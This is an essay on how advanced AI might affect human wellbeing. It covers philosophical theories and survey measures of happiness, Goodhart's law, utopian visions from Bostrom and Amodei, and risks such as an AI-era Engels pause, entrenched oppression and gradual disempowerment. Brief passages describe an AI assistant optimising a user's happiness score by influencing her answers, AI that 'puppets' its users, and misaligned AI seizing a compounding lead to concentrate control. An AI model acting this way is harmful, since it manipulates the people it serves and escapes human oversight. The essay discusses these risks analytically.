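# Human wellbeing under advanced AI: good and bad futures, and the problem of measuring happiness and meaning

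## What it means for a life to go well, and how wellbeing is measured

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers since Plato have disagreed about what it consists of, and in recent decades psychologists, economists and statistical offices have tried to measure it. Transformative AI is AI able to do most human work, with effects on society at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. Its potential effect on wellbeing is a pressing question in late 2026 because AI is already part of people's private lives as well as their work. *Flourishing Considerations for AI* (VanderWeele and Teubner, 2026) cites a study in which 72 per cent of teenagers had tried an AI companion, a chatbot built to act as a friend or partner.

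Suppose such AI brought abundance, so that nobody lacked for goods or needed a wage. What else would have to be true for people to be better off? The economist Ioana Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson’s article*, treats income, happiness, and meaning or purpose as separate dimensions of wellbeing that need not rise together. She thinks governments could replace lost wages through safety nets and an unconditional income, and that it may be harder to replace what jobs contribute to happiness and meaning. (She also doubts that AI will automate most jobs in the medium run, because work that requires someone to be physically present costs too much to automate. The question is a conditional one.)

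In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written during the Depression, John Maynard Keynes predicted that the standard of living in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high by 2030, barring major wars and a large rise in population. He reasoned that capital growing at 2 per cent a year would multiply about seven and a half times in a hundred years, and that technical efficiency was rising by more than 1 per cent a year. This would be enough to meet what he called absolute needs, the ones people feel whatever their neighbours have. He excluded the needs that only superiority over others can satisfy, which may have no limit because they rise with the general standard of living.

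Keynes saw only "the possibility of benefit" in the end of the struggle for subsistence. He thought evolution had fitted human beings for that struggle, so ending it would deprive them of their traditional purpose, and he wrote of the readjustment "with dread". People would then face their permanent problem of how to use their freedom "to live wisely and agreeably and well". He quoted the epitaph of an old charwoman whose heaven was to do nothing for ever while others sang the psalms, and remarked that life there would be tolerable only for the singers. His evidence was the rich of his own day. It seemed to him that those with an independent income and no duties or ties had mostly failed at the task. This evidence is weak because it is one man's impression of a small class, and Keynes himself felt sure that ordinary people would do better with a little practice. In the meantime, he proposed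 sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

The fifteen-hour week Keynes predicted has not arrived. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* says working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and attributes this to the well-off taking most of the productivity gains since then. So the society Keynes dreaded, in which nearly everyone has leisure and few have to work, remains hypothetical. He also never defined what he meant by living "wisely", "agreeably" and "well". "Agreeably" is about how a life feels to the person living it, while "wisely" and "well" seem to require something more.

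### Three theories of wellbeing

Philosophers who study wellbeing want to know what is good for a person in itself. Money does not qualify, since it is good only for what it buys. Moral goodness does not automatically qualify either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a donation to charity, which may be morally good even if it is unclear whether it makes the donor's own life go better. Philosophers usually divide the answers into three kinds, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more expansive classification, though it describes Parfit's as "now-standard".

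We can apply all three to one case, a fifty-year-old bookkeeper whose job AI has taken over. She has a secure income and a comfortable flat. An AI assistant plans her days well, with a walk when the weather is fine, a puzzle at the right level of difficulty, a series she enjoys, and a long talk in the evening about whatever is on her mind. She is rarely bored and almost never sad.

Hedonism is the view that wellbeing consists only in the balance of pleasure over pain. Pleasure here includes satisfactions such as finishing the puzzle. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known modern hedonist, measured pleasures by their duration and intensity. By that measure the bookkeeper is doing well, even though a machine arranges her enjoyments. The only objection open to Bentham is that her old job, irritations included, may have given her more pleasure. John Stuart Mill held that some pleasures are better in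 kind, and that people who know both kinds can tell which, so on his version it matters what the bookkeeper enjoys as well as how much.

The encyclopedia has a good case against the Bentham version. A soul waiting to be born may choose eighty years of a rich human life, or the life of an oyster, which feels one faint pleasure and can last as long as the soul likes. If duration and intensity are all that count, there must be some length at which the oyster's life is the better choice. Many people refuse to accept this at any length. Some hedonists accept it. (Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would feed a person any experiences they liked, raises a related doubt about pleasures with nothing real behind them.)

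Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants, whether or not she feels anything when it happens. Whether the bookkeeper is doing well therefore depends on what she wants, which the description left out. If she wants pleasant days, she is doing well. If she wants to be of use to somebody, or wants her brother to forgive her, the evenings with the assistant do nothing to fulfil that desire. Economists came to favour this theory for a practical reason: they can observe people's choices, which show their preferences, but not their pleasure. By that reasoning, her turning to the assistant every morning is itself evidence that it is good for her.

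People can want things that do them no good, and each revision of desire theories to address this has brought a new counterexample. Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, with severe suffering for anyone who goes without. If wellbeing is the sum of satisfied desires, addiction makes a person better off, because it adds a strong desire that is satisfied every day. A natural revision is to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, since most people would rather not be addicts. But an orphan raised in a monastery, free to leave and become a cook or a gardener, might stay because he has no conception of either life. His desire about his whole life would be satisfied, yet he might have been better off outside. Desire theorists can answer by counting only what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts.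 The bookkeeper may be in a similar position to the orphan if, after some years of arranged days, she can no longer imagine any other way to spend them.

Counting only the desires people would have with full information may not rescue the desire theory of wellbeing. John Rawls described a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants, above everything, to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this is the best life for her. Others take the example as a sign that people want things because they think them good, and that the theory is wrong to treat wanting something as what makes it good.

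That second group tends towards objective list theories, which hold that certain things are good for a person, and not only because they bring pleasure or satisfy desires. Friendship and knowledge are common entries, and some philosophers add achievement or autonomy. The bookkeeper's life is mixed by this standard. She has enjoyment, which most lists include, and some knowledge, if the evening talks teach her anything, but little achievement. Whether she has friendship depends on whether an AI assistant can be a friend, and her autonomy depends on how far she still decides what her days are for.

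List theorists disagree about what belongs on the list. Perfectionists hold that the goods on it are those that develop human nature, while others doubt that the items need anything in common beyond being good for people. A common objection is that list theories are elitist, since it seems high-handed to tell the bookkeeper that her life lacks things she neither enjoys nor wants. One reply is a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods benefit a person only when she enjoys or wants them, so sending the bookkeeper to a choir she hates would do her no good. Another reply is that nobody gains permission to impose something on her by believing it is good for her, so a strict list is compatible with very liberal politics.

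For most lives the choice of theory matters less than this suggests, because what people enjoy, what they want and what benefits them are usually much the same. In the bookkeeper's life they differ, and a world of abundance might contain a great many lives like hers.

### What surveys ask

Researchers mostly measure wellbeing by asking people about their own lives, and they call what people report subjective wellbeing. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, sets the guidelines that statistical offices use. Its *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) divides subjective wellbeing into life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia. By 2023, close to 90 per cent of OECD countries were collecting data on life satisfaction in national household surveys.

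Life evaluation is a person's considered judgment of their life. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) words the standard question as "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". The phrase "these days" is deliberately vague so that people judge their lives rather than report their current mood.

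Affect is pleasant and unpleasant feeling as people experience it. Questions about it cover a short, recent period. The OECD version lists feelings (happy, worried, calm, sad) and asks how much of yesterday the respondent felt each one, from 0 for "not at all" to 10 for "all of the time". The World Happiness Report describes a simpler yes-or-no question about whether the person experienced a feeling such as enjoyment or worry during a lot of the previous day. Because any one person's yesterday may have been unusual, the OECD advises against using its affect questions in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people.

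Eudaimonic measures, named after the Greek word usually translated as "happiness", assess whether people find meaning and purpose in what they do. The OECD also includes a sense of competence, autonomy and personal growth. Its main question is how far "you feel the things you do in your life are worthwhile", again on a scale from 0 to 10. Respondents decide for themselves what counts as worthwhile. The guidelines warn against placing the question where it would make them think of achievements at work in particular, and warn translators that it is not about whether life is worth living.

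The best-known single question in the field is a life evaluation now called the Cantril ladder, which the American social researcher Hadley Cantril published in 1965. The interviewer asks respondents to picture a ladder with steps numbered from 0 at the bottom, "the worst possible life for you", to 10 at the top, "the best possible life for you", and to name the step on which they "personally feel" they stand "at this time". The question is easier to translate because it uses neither "happiness" nor "satisfaction". Cantril called the scale self-anchoring because respondents supply their own idea of the best and worst lives, which leaves open whether one person's 7 is the same as another's.

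The polling company Gallup has asked people around the world the ladder question since 2005, surveying about 1,000 people a year in most countries. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by their average answer over three years. Gallup also asks people which step they expect to be on in about five years, and uses both answers to sort them into three groups. People who place themselves at 7 or above now and expect to be at 8 or above are "thriving". Those who answer 4 or below to both questions are "suffering", and everyone else is "struggling".

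These families correspond only loosely to the philosophers' theories. Affect questions come closest to hedonism. The ladder partly resembles a desire theory that gives weight to wants about one's whole life, since the respondent decides what the top step would be. The worthwhile question resembles an objective list theory, but it records only whether a person feels that her activities are worthwhile. Finding out whether they actually are requires looking at more than feelings and self-assessments. The OECD treats subjective wellbeing as one component of wellbeing, alongside health, knowledge, safety and social connections. VanderWeele and Teubner prefer the word flourishing, for a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good, and their short questionnaire covers character and relationships as well as happiness.

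People who measure wellbeing do not always keep to one theory either. The World Happiness Report defines wellbeing as a person's inner state and treats health, wealth and relationships as good because they help people feel good, which is close to plain hedonism. Yet its ranking uses the ladder and leaves out affect, on the grounds that life evaluations are more stable than reports of daily emotion and reflect the circumstances of a whole life.

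The bookkeeper could answer a question from each family in about a minute. She might rate her happiness yesterday at 9, place herself on step 7 of the ladder, and then hesitate over whether the things she does are worthwhile. A government that asked only about yesterday would conclude that she is doing well.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Each of these answers is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one cares about. A proxy is useful as long as it changes with what it stands for, as a thermometer reading rises and falls with a fever. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once people or systems optimise for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original formulation, in which a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control.

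School tests are an everyday example of how a measure can become less reliable when people are under pressure to raise it, and The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* mentions them among others. A test score is a fair sign of how well a pupil can think while the main way to score well is to learn the subject. Once a school's reputation depends on the scores, teachers drill the formats that come up every year and drop what the test leaves out. Scores rise, but the pupils may think no better than before. This can happen without any cheating, because teaching the test also raises scores and is easier than teaching the subject.

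How much this matters for wellbeing depends on how hard anyone tries to raise the number. A statistical office that surveys a sample of households about their lives once a year does almost nothing to influence the answers. But if a company trained the bookkeeper's assistant to raise her daily happiness score, that training would strongly push the assistant to influence her answers, and it could try every evening.

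## Good futures: from abundance to a world that does not need human effort

Descriptions of a good future with AI differ in how much of present life would change. The bookkeeper with her arranged days falls somewhere in the middle. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if they developed superintelligent AI safely and used it well. Daniel Smith, in *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, lists five kinds of utopia from the book, from the smallest change to the largest, though they need not occur in that order.

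### Five steps away from the present

The smallest change is better government and culture. Smith mentions feminist and Marxist versions, so what counts as better depends on whom you ask. Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* of Bostrom, gives fair distribution and free, high-quality health care as typical features of such "shallow" utopias. People still work, fall ill and die. The bookkeeper would still keep books, but for a decent employer. People gain security and fairer treatment and lose almost nothing, though a few campaigners may miss campaigning.

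The next step is post-scarcity. There is plenty for everyone, though people still have to work to turn resources into things they can use. This adds food, housing and medicine for those who lack them, and takes away the fear of going without. Jobs remain, and so does whatever people get from them besides a wage. (The label is slippery. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* applies it to a world in which AI does all economically valuable work at almost no cost, which is a good deal further along.)

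Population growth might bring abundance to an end. Smith reports Bostrom's argument that land is finite, so countries would have to control population growth together or it would use up the surplus. Birth rates have tended to fall as countries grow richer, so growth from ordinary families is a remote danger. The danger is more serious if human minds can one day run as software and copy themselves, a case Bostrom has also considered.

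The bookkeeper lives in a post-work utopia, where nobody has to sell their labour. Millions of people escape dull work and bad bosses. She gains time but loses colleagues, a timetable, and the knowledge that her work supports her. She may also lose standing. Smith points out that some people might keep working for status, which stays scarce however rich everyone becomes, because only so many people can go to Oxford. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) treats such positional goods as a limit on even the most advanced utopia.

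Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy". People without jobs would still have plenty to do that would go undone, or go worse, without them. His remedy is a leisure culture, which would teach people to enjoy sport, art, nature, games and conversation, and to develop their abilities through them. Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review also called *Deep Utopia*, finds this remedy persuasive, partly because Bostrom gives historical precedents.

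In the post-instrumental world, nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. After losing her job, the bookkeeper still had to walk to stay fit and study if she wanted to learn Italian. Now tiny robots condition her muscles while she sleeps, and an AI edits the language into her brain. Smith's example is Bill Gates, who already has no need to work but still has to brush his own teeth. In this world, they would be cleaned without any effort from him. People no longer have to do anything tedious to be healthy or skilled, but they also lose their usefulness to others, even outside employment. Bostrom calls this "deep redundancy". A retired woman who minds her grandchildren is useful to them today, but AI might bring them up better than she can.

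Some human effort would still be useful. The Independent gives the example of a child's drawing for its parents, which no AI can improve on, presumably because the parents want it from that child. If this example is typical, people would remain useful to each other mainly in relationships where it matters who does something. Bostrom is still optimistic about life in this world, partly because AI could deliberately set people absorbing challenges.

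The largest change is what Bostrom calls a plastic utopia, in which people can also alter human nature. They can learn or forget skills at will and control their moods, so nobody has to be bored or unhappy. Alexander describes a walk in the woods that combines the joy of a first child's birth with Einstein's excitement at first glimpsing relativity. In the same way, people could produce the feeling that life is meaningful.

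They would lose the ordinary connection between how they feel and how their lives are going, which surveys of wellbeing depend on. If the bookkeeper can set her happiness to 10, an interviewer who asks how happy she was yesterday learns nothing else about her life from her answer of 10. The same is true of asking whether her activities are worthwhile, since she can adjust that feeling too. It is also unclear whether the respondents would be human. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* objects that Bostrom explores only how humans would fare, although people who lived to see such a world would want to change, and most of its inhabitants would therefore no longer be human.

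### A developer's forecast

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, a biophysicist by training who runs the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, his account of a good future. He admits that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise the benefits of what they sell. He assumes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks at a time, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then considers what could happen in the five to ten years after such AI exists.

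He expects something between an overnight transformation and a minor effect, because intelligence is only one of the things that progress requires. An air force short of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Similarly, even a very capable AI would have to wait for cells to grow and data to come in, and it would be limited by laws, people's habits, and systems too chaotic to predict.

Amodei gives the most detail on health. He estimates that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, happen about once a year and together drive more than half of progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and the discoveries often come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Amodei infers that a shortage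 of talent limits discovery, and that AI could raise the rate at least tenfold, enough for a century of progress in ten years. He doubts that a hundredfold increase is possible, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

From this he predicts prevention and treatment for nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95 per cent or more in cancer cases and deaths, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He argues partly that these figures continue existing trends, but the trends support them unevenly. He puts the fall in cancer death rates at about 2 per cent a year, which would reduce them by 87 per cent in a century and take nearly 150 years to reach 95 per cent. Life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, but he concedes that this came mostly from preventing early deaths, often in childhood, and that slowing ageing is a different task. He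 thinks slowing ageing may depend above all on biological markers of ageing that resist Goodhart's law, since a drug could otherwise improve a marker without making anyone live longer.

He extends the same reasoning to the mind. New drugs, direct measurement and stimulation of neurons, better theories of the brain, and behavioural help such as an AI coach could together cure most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction. Everyday anxiety and poor concentration might disappear too, and people might spend more of their lives feeling love, inspiration or meditative peace.

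These predictions, if they came true, would affect wellbeing more directly than any of his others, at least the part of it that consists of feeling, but he has less support for them. He says that he is no expert in psychiatric disease, and he offers no trend for it like the one for cancer. Some people have extraordinary moments, which shows that brains are capable of them, but we don't know from this how often anyone could have such moments before they became ordinary.

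These predictions come in a different order from Bostrom's steps. Drugs that adjust mood, along with full control over weight, appearance and reproduction, would give people a modest version of the plastic utopia within a decade, while many still had jobs. Amodei is much less confident about better government, the smallest change on Bostrom's list. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace by default, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance.

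He is more cautious about poverty than about disease, because economies involve corruption, weak institutions and people who distrust outside help. He thinks perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. For incomes, he describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20 per cent a year. Half of this growth would come from better economic decisions, as in several East Asian economies that sustained about 10 per cent in the late twentieth century, and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. At that rate, his starting figure of $2,000 per person would rise to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, ignoring population growth. The region would therefore need the full decade to reach China's present income,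 and would then have about a sixth of the $75,000 per person he gives for the United States today.

He is least specific about work and meaning, and says this part of his essay is short because he lacks clear answers. He thinks a task is not meaningless just because an AI could do it better, since most people are not the best in the world at anything and do not seem to mind. He enjoys swimming, video games and talking to friends, none of which has economic value. He also thinks that meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people could still spend years on a difficult project for its own sake.

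This argument draws on the leisure of a man with a demanding job. An evening of video games may be satisfying partly because it follows a day of work, and the bookkeeper no longer has workdays. He also argues that hunter-gatherers might have thought our society had no purpose, because it has no hunting or hunting rituals. That is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that life will feel empty, but it is weaker evidence that people will always find a new purpose, because most people still had to work to live during the earlier transitions.

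He thinks the harder question is how people would make a living. He expects that AI will eventually become so cheap and capable that human labour earns little or nothing. One possible response he mentions is a universal basic income, though he suspects it would be only a small part of the answer. Another is an economy of AI systems that distributes resources to people. He does not think anyone has yet done a good job of envisioning what would work.

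By January 2026, Amodei had become more definite about the danger to jobs, predicting in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. His view of meaning had hardly changed. He calls purpose "a matter of attitude" and wants society to break the link between producing economic value and having self-worth. He does not explain how to do this, and he acknowledges that society may handle it badly.

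Amodei's new worry is about people whom AI systems have "puppeted". An AI watches such a person's every move and tells her exactly what to do and say, and her life goes well in a sense, but without freedom or any pride of accomplishment. The bookkeeper's assistant is a mild case. Amodei thus accepts that a life can be pleasant and still lack something important, which hedonists deny. As a safeguard, he proposes building AI that has its users' long-term interests at heart "in a way thoughtful people would endorse". He hopes to get there partly by improving Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants its AI model to have.

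### How much abundance to expect

The case for radical abundance rests mostly on one economic argument. Today an economy's output depends on how many people work and how productive they are. Bostrom claims, in a passage Smith quotes, that with sufficiently advanced automation "capital becomes a substitute for labor". An economy could then expand by building machines that build more machines and invent better ones. Amodei describes a scenario in which the economy grows by 10 to 20 per cent a year. At 10 per cent, the growth in capital that Keynes expected over a century would take 21 years, and at 20 per cent it would take 11.

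Sceptics reply that the work AI cannot speed up will limit how much total output can grow. Suppose AI does four fifths of all work instantly and for free, while the remaining fifth, such as some nursing and the running of clinical trials, takes as many human hours as before. If people need the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, total output can rise at most fivefold, even after everyone has moved into the remaining jobs. Economists call a related effect Baumol's cost disease, in which a growing share of spending goes to things that still need people as machines make other things cheaper.

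Amodei names the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias as careful thinkers who have raised a similar concern, though he doubts that they fully hold it. He concedes much of it for the short run in his own list of limits on intelligence. Over a longer period, he expects AI to find ways around most obstacles, such as by replacing experiments on live animals with laboratory methods. He also expects powerful AI to speed up robotics, so he is less confident than Marinescu that physical work will stay with people. The disagreement is about how much work will resist automation and for how long, and no existing economy provides the evidence to settle it.

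This matters less for wellbeing than the growth rates suggest. A fivefold rise is within the range that Keynes thought would meet people's absolute needs, so post-scarcity could arrive even if the sceptics are right. Work would not disappear in that case, because people would still be doing the remaining fifth of it. Having both plenty and jobs may be the better outcome for anyone who worries about purpose.

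All this concerns total abundance, which can grow without everyone sharing in it. Smith complains that Bostrom mostly neglects class. He asks "utopia for who?" and doubts that the rich of Silicon Valley would share their income with the people of Pakistan or Chad. Amodei takes the problem of distribution seriously enough to call for progressive taxation, perhaps aimed at AI companies in particular.

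### What the abundance is for

Amodei and Bostrom can both be criticized for describing means without specifying the ends. This is fairly clear in Amodei's case, since he gives figures for cancer and economic growth but only a few paragraphs on what people would do with their long, healthy lives. Bostrom devotes a whole book to the question, yet Hammerton thinks he leaves the central part of it unanswered. Bostrom suggests that pleasure and intense experiences of beauty might make up for a loss of meaning. To know whether they would, we need a way to weigh one source of value against another, which he does not provide.

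Alexander wanted stories about people in a deep utopia, but he is not sure that he could write one in which a reader would recognise their lives as happy and meaningful. His weightlifting example suggests why this is hard. Bostrom counts sport among the things that would still be worth doing, but that answer is less convincing once someone works out the details. Alexander supposes that science has fully explained both genes and training, so a computer can tell every lifter exactly how much they will lift in two years. A few people with the right genes then compete to follow the perfect regimen, and one of them loses his chance of winning because he missed a session for his mother's funeral.

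One reply is that the means in question serve almost any end. Malaria is bad for people on every theory of wellbeing, and nobody has to settle what a good life is before wanting to be rid of it. Amodei adds that societies tend to resolve questions about meaning slowly and in a decentralised way, and if so a blank may be more honest than a plan. (Hammerton suggests a different defence for Bostrom, that technical value theory was never the purpose of the book.)

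The reply is a good one for post-scarcity, and perhaps for a world without work, but it fails once people can change what they want. A cure for malaria helps a person pursue the aims she already has. If she can edit her aims, she has to decide which ones to have, and more technology does not make that decision for her. The blank therefore matters more in this kind of future than in less ambitious ones.

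### Whether one utopia could suit everyone

Anyone who did specify the ends would probably choose their own. A reviewer of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) on the blog Bayesian Investor thinks Bostrom is too concerned with satisfying the present values of the people who debate utopia and AI. Bostrom mentions only briefly that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and the reviewer finds this a stronger argument than his main ones. Someone who had learned not to strive might lose nothing she valued in the post-instrumental world.

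Amodei concedes that his vision "embodies values and political choices that not everyone will agree with", but he thinks most attempts to imagine a good world end up in roughly the same place. In his view, widely shared intuitions about fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy lead to democracy, the rule of law and Enlightenment values. Such agreement is plausible on whether children should die of preventable disease, but much less plausible on how people should spend their lives.

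His attitude to people who refuse the benefits of AI shows the difficulty. He calls their refusal "the opt-out problem" and expects it to fade, though he rules out coercion. He fears that the people least able to make good decisions will reject the tools that could help them and fall further behind. Some might, but others may understand what they are being offered and still want a different kind of life.

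In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that people differ too much for any single community to be best for all of them. His utopia is therefore a framework in which people can found, join and leave communities of many kinds, and no community may force its way of life on the others. It could include a monastery, a commune and a city run by machines.

Bostrom mentions a similar idea almost in passing, and it is Alexander's favorite in the book. Some zones could exclude utopian technology, so that a climber who falls on Everest really dies. Alexander extends this to farming villages like those of the Amish, where people go hungry if the corn fails. But he notes that a climber lying in a crevasse may regret her choice and shout for rescue, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether to honor such a plea.

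A right to leave also protects only people who can want to leave, and the orphan in the monastery could not. In a plastic world, a community could edit its members' desires so that none ever wanted to leave. Somebody would have to forbid this and make sure children heard about other ways of living. Whoever controlled an AI strong enough to enforce such rules everywhere would hold much of the power that Nozick wanted to spread out. And if the philosopher William MacAskill is right that the best futures are a narrow target, most communities that chose for themselves might miss it.

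## Bad futures, and futures that are pleasant but poor

A future can miss that target without anyone dying. The gains from AI could go to a few people for a generation while everyone else waits. A regime could use AI to oppress people and stay in power forever. Governments and companies could slowly stop looking after people whose work they no longer need. Life could also be comfortable but lack much of what makes it good. These problems need different remedies. A generous income for everybody would spare people most of the hardship of a bad transition, but it would not stop a comfortable world from being shallow.

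### A long and harmful transition

The Industrial Revolution made Britain richer long before it made most British workers richer. On widely used estimates, output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, wages rose by 123 per cent and output per worker by 90 per cent. Economic historians call the earlier period the Engels pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that the profit rate doubled and that profits took a growing share of national income at the expense of labour and land. On his account, new machines raised the return on capital, and their owners put the profits into more machines. Wages began to keep pace with output only after the middle of the century.

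The economist Betsey Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, treats the pause as a warning about AI. She dates it from 1760 to 1840 and notes that the typical person born as the new technology took off had stopped working before it benefited people like them. Health took even longer to improve. Life expectancy in England and Wales broadly stagnated until the 1870s because people had moved into crowded cities with poor sanitation and air full of coal smoke, and higher wages did not by themselves provide sewers.

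She expects AI to repeat the delay because companies can copy a model at almost no cost, so a few firms could capture most of its value before typical wages rise. She also expects work to get harder before it gets scarcer, as happened with household appliances. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners made chores faster, but people began to expect whiter sheets and more elaborate meals, and in 1965 American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework. Likewise, an employer may want three reports instead of one from an office worker who has an AI assistant.

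Historians disagree about what happened in the pause. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees that the buying power of workers' earnings lagged behind output, but he finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true if the things workers made became cheaper relative to the things they bought. A weaver's wage might then buy much more cloth but little more bread. *Unreal wages?* (2018) questions the wage figures themselves, because most estimates start from a day's pay and nobody knows how many days a year labourers worked. Records of workers hired by the year suggest that these estimates understate labour incomes during the Industrial Revolution. The same study attributes early growth to an "Industrious Revolution" in which people worked more, so they probably gave up rest for some of the extra income.

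A weaker form of Stevenson's warning still holds after these corrections, because a long delay harms people whether or not profits caused it. But the remedy may depend on the cause. A government can tax the gains from AI if owners keep them. If the problem is prices, the bookkeeper gains little from nearly free software while her rent and her mother's nursing care cost as much as before.

Britain's pause in wage growth ended because Parliament banned factory work for children under nine in 1833, workers organised, and employers still needed workers, so rising productivity eventually raised wages. Transformative AI would remove the need for workers, so nothing in the labour market would end a second pause, and most people would depend on whoever owned or taxed the machines.

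### Oppression that lasts

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research group Forethought, William MacAskill (2025) and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argue that abundance alone does not make people free. They write that since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, rigid rank and cruel punishment. They attribute this to prevailing moral beliefs rather than a shortage of resources. A richer society with the same beliefs could therefore keep these practices.

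Oppressive rulers have always depended on other people, which has limited what they could do. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can leak information or delay. Death has also limited how long any dictator could rule. AI could weaken all of these limits by doing the work of the soldiers and officials, watching everyone at once, and continuing to carry out a ruler's orders after his death.

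Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, count such an outcome as an existential risk even if nobody dies, because humans would be stuck permanently in a far worse condition than they could have had. They worry mainly about an AI whose goals conflict with human ones. They expect control to end up in one place, since software can be copied perfectly at no cost and a system with a small lead can use it to improve itself faster than its rivals. The same reasoning applies to a small group of people in charge of the leading system. The reasoning is weaker if the lead does not compound, because several systems of similar strength might then hold each other back, though Growiec and Prettner doubt that humans would do well in that case either.

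People can cause mass suffering without wanting to. Moorhouse and MacAskill's example is animal farming, in which tens of billions of animals a year live in misery, although most of the people who pay for it only want cheap food. They fear something similar for digital minds, if such minds can suffer and people own them as they own software. MacAskill nevertheless spends most of the series on good things that a future might lack. He gives suffering perhaps four to ten times the weight of happiness, but he expects people to create terrible things less often than they pass up wonderful ones. He is "far from certain" that focusing on missed good things is the right priority.

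### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of their societies without anyone seizing it. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that small improvements in AI could cause this, even if AI systems make no coordinated attempt to gain power. It would be enough for machines to become more competitive than people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship.

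The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly out of good intentions and partly because they have needed them. Companies need staff who turn up, and governments need taxes, soldiers and enough consent to govern. A culture that left its members unable to work or raise children would not have lasted. These needs give ordinary people some leverage even in countries where they cannot vote.

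AI would remove the needs one at a time. Companies would replace staff because their competitors had done so. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens were healthy and educated. AI would write most songs and news and keep people company, so culture could become worse for people without incurring any of the old penalties. Each loss would make the others worse. People with less money have less political influence, and a state that can ignore them is slower to protect their incomes. The bookkeeper's secure income now depends entirely on a political decision to keep paying it, and she has no labour to withdraw if the payments shrink.

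Her former employer's shareholders are better off, which is the basis of the main objection. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument, points out that humans would still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own them, and if they do, governments can tax those wages heavily. People with money would also decide which culture sells. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could use truthful AI advisers to see the danger coming and agree to avoid it. The notes therefore estimate that the disempowerment of every human, by AI that reliably does what its operators intend, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

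This is a good reply to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it is little comfort to the bookkeeper, who owns no shares. Her life may go equally badly whether a few people who can ignore her keep control or nobody does.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, has a different objection, that people would fight back. In his view, gradual scenarios include every kind of feedback that worsens the problem and none that slows it, so society in them slides towards catastrophe with no real opposition. He thinks people respond to what they believe about AI as much as to what it does, just as customers can ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money in a panic. The mere expectation of very powerful AI could therefore set off conflict before the AI exists, a break he calls a "social singularity".

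The Engels pause supports him, since it produced the Luddites and the Chartists as well as the factory laws. But workers then could stop production by walking out. Such resistance is likely to work best early on, while employers and governments still need people, and it requires people to notice in time that they are losing something.

The rough notes suggest that people would notice AI exploiting them, because those it exploited would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were flourishing. This is plausible for someone who neglects her health and friends for a screen, but less so for someone who looks perfectly well.

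### Worlds that are pleasant but poor

Everyone looks well in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932). The World State grows embryos in bottles and sorts them into castes, from the Alphas who manage things to the Epsilons who do the simplest work. It stunts the lower castes before birth by limiting their oxygen. Nurses use loud noises and electric shocks to teach Delta babies to fear books and flowers, and recorded voices repeat moral lessons to sleeping children. Adults have games, casual sex and films they can feel as well as see. When something still upsets them, they take soma, a drug that brings contentment without a hangover.

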